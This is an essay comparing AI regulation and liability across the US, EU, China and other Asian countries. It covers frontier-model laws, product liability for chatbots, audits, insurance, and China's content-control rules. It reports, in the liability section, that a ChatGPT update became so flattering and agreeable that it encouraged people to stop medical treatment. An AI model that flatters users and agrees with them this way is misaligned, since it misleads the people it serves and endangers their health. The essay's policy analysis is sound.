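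SB 53 is milder than SB 1047. It requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, whereas the earlier bill would have required them to show reasonable assurance that a model was safe. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, the privacy lawyer Haley Fine sees California following Europe again, as its privacy law followed the GDPR. If so, the AI Act has had some influence abroad even without the Brussels effect that G'sell no longer expects, though Fine finds few similarities between SB 53 and the AI Act.

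G'sell defends the EU in Silicon Valley by pointing to the many different state laws in the United States. Technology executives constantly complain about this variety, and G'sell cites Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who spoke of 51 different regulations. In response, G'sell argues for one European law instead of 27. Gerard de Graaf, the EU's digital envoy to the United States, made the same argument at the Stanford panel.

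This is a good argument for a single law, but it doesn't show how strict that law should be. The failed moratorium would also have reduced fragmentation, by leaving companies with very few rules to follow. The rules for frontier developers are also less fragmented than they appear from the totals. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes Illinois's law as the third in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set.

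### Liability after harm

European-style prior obligations are duties a developer must meet before or while a product is on the market. G'sell argues that Americans who reject them will have to face liability instead. In 2024, it was far from clear that developers would be liable. US law shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. The two legislators who wrote that rule think it does not protect generative AI, but no court had decided the question. Product liability was just as uncertain. Courts had seldom treated software as a product, and G'sell expected developers to argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output.

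At the Stanford panel, G'sell spoke about a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions. In May 2025, a federal judge let the family's suit go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. This early ruling by a trial court does not bind other courts.

G'sell gave that death as a reason for proactive regulation. In the later interview they used similar cases to argue for liability, and mentioned seven complaints filed together in California against OpenAI over young people who had killed themselves after talking to ChatGPT. It is hard to say what was defective in such cases because a chatbot's answers depend on what the user types, so a single terrible answer proves little about the product. G'sell would have courts examine how the company developed, tested and released the model.

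One example is an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and so eager to agree that it encouraged people to stop their medical treatment. A court that looked only at one conversation would have to decide whether the words in it were a defect. Under G'sell's approach, the court would ask what testing OpenAI had done before releasing the update, and whether better testing would have revealed the problem.

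The draft raises the possibility that the voluntary commitments could establish a standard of care, meaning the level of caution the law expects. This would give them a use they lacked in 2023. A company that promised to test its models before release and then did not would be in a weak position. The safety frameworks developers now publish under SB 53 could serve the same purpose.

A family that proves careless testing must also show that the carelessness caused the death, which is hard when the person was already ill or when another version of the chatbot might have responded in much the same way. The company holds the records that could settle the matter.

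The EU has made some of this easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the producer strictly liable for harm from a defect, so victims need not prove carelessness. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A proposed AI Liability Directive covered claims that do depend on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and link a company's failings to the harm. The EU withdrew it in 2025, which *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) cites as an example of how quickly AI law is changing.

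Under the surviving directive, a European victim still has to show that the product was defective, which G'sell finds very hard to judge with a chatbot. She wants courts to examine the developer's conduct instead, but claims on that basis remain mostly a matter for national law. On this point, Europe therefore has the 27 sets of rules that the AI Act was supposed to prevent.

### Audits and insurers

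G'sell advocates independent audits before release rather than relying on lawsuits alone, arguing that developers cannot be the only judges of their own products. If the law does not require an audit, an insurer might, and a company that cannot get cover for an untested model will have it tested. This brings G'sell closer to Howell's preference for redress and insurance.

G'sell admits that the largest developers are rich enough to do without conventional insurance. Pressure from insurers would fall on smaller companies that build products on other people's models, and on businesses that let AI agents act for them. A small firm can have its own application audited, but it cannot inspect the underlying model. Its insurer could require an audit from the model's developer, and if enough insurers did so, the developer might agree to one. Developers can also weaken that pressure by carrying the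 risk themselves. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already promise to cover certain customers against copyright claims, so those customers have less need of insurance.

The other limit G'sell concedes is that some insurers consider AI errors uninsurable. Insurers base prices on past losses, but a model's losses last year are a poor guide to its risks after it has changed several times. Other insurers are willing to try, and G'sell, who has only begun to research the question, expects it to be fruitful. Audits might supply some of the missing data, but insurers may find it simpler to exclude AI from their policies, in which case nobody would ask for an audit.

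Uninsured companies are also a problem for victims, who may collect very little if they win damages and the company then goes bankrupt. A state could make insurance compulsory, as states do for drivers, but that would be a prior obligation, and G'sell turned to insurance because Americans did not want prior obligations.

The states have since shown that this reluctance is mainly federal. Illinois will require annual audits of the large developers that insurers have the least power over. But these audits cover a company's safety practices, whereas G'sell wants an outsider to check each product before it goes on sale. A careless update like the one that made ChatGPT too flattering could still reach users between audits.

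## China and its Asian neighbours: content control and lighter laws

China already requires companies to assess many chatbots before launch, but a company may carry out the assessment itself, and much of it concerns forbidden content. The requirement therefore only partly resembles what G'sell wants from American developers. In her 2024 report, G'sell traces these duties through four instruments. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led work on the first three, and a national standards committee wrote the fourth.

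### The four instruments

The algorithm recommendation provisions of December 2021 cover software that decides what people see online, such as video feeds and search rankings. Their main novelty was a state registry, with which any service able to influence public opinion or mobilise the public must file details of its algorithm, including a self-assessment. The provisions also let users switch off recommendations, and they ban fake accounts that manipulate opinion.

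The deep synthesis rules followed on 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. The government was mainly worried about deepfakes, but the rules apply to software that generates any kind of content, including text. They added requirements that providers label content that could mislead the public and verify users' identities before serving them, for example through a phone number or identity card. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing.

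The interim measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, extended control to training data, which must come from lawful sources and respect copyright and privacy. They also treat the provider as the producer of whatever its model generates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it to the authorities and correct the model, for instance by further training. Forbidden content ranges from terrorism and obscenity to material that harms the nation's image. Providers must also uphold "socialist values", which the measures do not define.

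The basic safety requirements of February 2024 set numerical standards for these duties. They list 31 risks, including discrimination, copyright infringement and violations of socialist values, and specify how to test for them. They also require providers to monitor what users type.

### One chatbot under all four

A company in China that wants to offer the public a general chatbot built on another developer's model must use a model registered with the authorities. This requirement also applies to Meta's open Llama models, even though Alibaba and Baidu support them on their cloud services.

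If the company trains the model further, it must first assess each data source and reject any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and at least 96% of them must be free of the 31 risks. The company also needs a list of over 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it should update weekly.

The company must also test the chatbot's answers. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the company cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse everything political.

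The CAC decides which services count as able to influence public opinion, using criteria from 2018 that cover forums, chat groups, short videos and "information sharing". A general chatbot open to everyone would probably qualify. The company would then have to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. It would also have to assess any later feature that could affect public opinion before launching it.

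Once the chatbot is running, the company has to label misleading content and handle complaints. If someone enters forbidden prompts three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company should take action, such as suspending that person's service.

The interim measures exempt businesses that do not serve the public, so they would not cover a bank that gave the same chatbot only to its own staff. The chatbot would be just as likely to produce false information, but far fewer people would see it.

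Companies cannot avoid the measures by using another company's model. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that had connected to another firm's image generator and produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese cartoon hero. The court held that the website was itself a provider, and faulted it for having no complaints system, labels or warning about intellectual property. But it awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 the plaintiff wanted, and warned against placing excessive obligations on providers.

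### Principles, risks and shared aims

G'sell calls the Chinese approach principle-based because its rules apply regardless of risk. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* also says that no Chinese regulation formally sets out a risk-based framework, but infers that the government's top priority is keeping control of information. In April 2026, the state newspaper China Daily presented the system as an alternative to "purely principle-based" laws, saying that it deals with concrete problems as they emerge.

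G'sell's label is a little misleading, because the heaviest duties depend mainly on one risk, a service's power over public opinion. A chatbot for the general public therefore faces more scrutiny than an internal program that ranks job applicants, although the program could do more harm to the people it ranks. Under the AI Act, the ranking program would face more scrutiny than the chatbot.

A comprehensive statute might bring China closer to the European model. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the national legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 included AI legislation, but no official draft has appeared. One academic proposal would require licences for high-risk AI, and another recommends a risk-based approach.

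Many aims of China's existing rules are familiar in the West. G'sell found that the rules address most of the risks in the 2024 report, though not the environmental ones. China's 2021 privacy law closely resembles the GDPR but is more lenient in letting developers make reasonable use of lawfully public personal data without consent, unless the person objects or the effect on them could be significant. The courts protect individuals too. In April 2024 a Beijing court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan after two companies used recordings of her voice without her consent to develop a speech generator. The same court had earlier recognised a user's copyright in an AI-generated image because he had chosen more than 150 prompts and repeatedly adjusted them. The US Copyright Office generally considers prompts alone insufficient for copyright.

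Chinese labelling guidelines call for an invisible mark that includes at least the service provider's name. Viewers can see from a visible label that a picture is artificial, and the authorities can use the hidden mark to find out which company to ask about it. Because that company has verified its users' identities, it may be able to name the person who made the picture. The AI Act also requires marks that software can detect, but it does not require chatbot providers to verify their users' identities.

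### Command and control, with consultation

G'sell puts China at the command-and-control end of the scale in the 2024 report, and according to the July draft, China leaves little room for self-regulation or co-regulation. Yet in the interview with Renaissance Numérique, G'sell called the Chinese model "quite flexible" apart from its surveillance rules, and described non-binding guidelines and extensive dialogue between companies and the regulator.

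G'sell travelled to Asia for research in 2025 and built ties with universities in Singapore, Seoul and Taiwan. This may have changed G'sell's view, but the paper's 2024 draft already contained evidence that Chinese regulators were flexible. The first version of the interim measures covered research institutions, prohibited user profiling and gave providers three months to prevent illegal content from recurring. The regulators removed all three provisions after companies and others commented. The standards committee also relaxed a planned blacklist of training sources.

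Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, describe much the same process. They argue that Chinese rules emerge from repeated exchanges among mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks, even though the rules look centralised. China is also developing technical standards. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that it had issued 30 national AI standards by September 2025 and was working on 84 more.

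G'sell's two descriptions are partly compatible, since a state can consult companies while writing a rule and still punish them for breaking it. But the dialogue she describes in the interview is very close to co-regulation, which the 2024 report therefore seems to have underestimated in China. The country belongs at the command-and-control end for content, and nearer the middle for technical matters such as security. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* cites a similar criticism by Wenlong Li, who argues that labels such as "state-led" do not capture how complex and changeable each system is.

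Flexibility has limits when the regulator controls access to the market. The basic safety requirements are a technical standard rather than a law, but a company can hardly treat them as optional, because it must submit an assessment based on them when it registers a service. It may also hesitate to argue with an agency whose approval it needs. G'sell's exception for surveillance is large, since content control affects training data, tests, user accounts and prompts.

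G'sell understood that the Chinese state also gives the developers it controls considerable incentives, including free or nearly free electricity for data centres. These incentives give officials a reason to keep the technical rules manageable and companies a reason to cooperate on content.

### Is China alone in addressing addiction?

In the interview, G'sell said the Chinese were the only ones genuinely concerned about addiction, and that Americans completely rejected rules on it. China's 2021 provisions prohibit algorithms that lead users into addiction, and its interim measures require providers to prevent minors from relying too heavily on generative AI.

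On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies went further and issued measures on AI services that imitate human interaction. According to the University of Cologne's blog on AI regulation, Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. The blog describes young users whose relationships with personalised AI partners have lasted months or years. A December 2025 draft of the measures would have required providers to assess users' dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

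But some American states had acted before China issued these measures. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In New York, companies must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders for minors, with a suggestion to take a break. It also lets people sue if a violation harms them.

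G'sell's claim is therefore too strong, though partly right. The American laws focus on suicide and on making clear that the companion is a machine, whereas the Chinese measures address dependence directly. California's legislators also dropped a clause from SB 243 that would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking. That clause would have changed the product itself, whereas users can dismiss a reminder.

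The Chinese approach has a drawback that G'sell should take seriously. G'sell told Renaissance Numérique that their greatest fear is millions of people confiding in a machine, because a few companies then know everything about those people. A provider that has to detect emotional dependence must analyse those same conversations. In China, it must also verify its users' identities and report illegal content to the authorities.

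### South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

G'sell found the other Asian countries they visited more pragmatic than Europe and more concerned about risks than Silicon Valley. According to G'sell, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan assume that the large models will come from the United States or China. Companies there build applications on those models, often on open Chinese ones, so regulators concentrate on the applications.

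The interview appeared in English in June 2026 but probably dates from December 2025. G'sell said that Trump's order against state AI laws had just come out and that Taiwan was still drafting its own law. They considered South Korea the only one of the three with "a real law". All three now have one:

| | Law | In force | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Labels for generated content; risk management for high-impact uses; fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) after a grace period of at least a year |
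| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Fully since September 2025 | A national AI plan and a duty on companies to cooperate with the government; no penalties |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | January 2026 | General principles; instructions to the government to develop rules on risk |

Japan passed its AI law in May 2025, well before the interview. G'sell may have left it out because it has no penalties. In 2024 they had expected Japan to move gradually towards AI legislation, and it did. The draft had mentioned binding rules for high-risk systems, but the law contains none.

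South Korea fits G'sell's description less well than the other two. Since 2025, its government has funded domestic companies to build large models, so it evidently does not intend to leave them all to the Americans and the Chinese. Its AI Basic Act also regulates more than applications, imposing safety duties on the most advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. Few Korean developers are likely to reach it soon.

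Building on Chinese models also carries risks that a law on applications cannot fully address. G'sell notes that China's regulators focus on the domestic market and do not specifically address companies that serve users abroad, so a Korean or Taiwanese firm cannot assume that anyone has tested a Chinese model for its own customers. The developer may also have filtered the training data to satisfy the Chinese authorities, which could affect the model's answers on subjects such as Taiwan's history. A Taiwanese regulator could detect a slanted answer by testing the finished application, but it could not force the Chinese developer to disclose the data.
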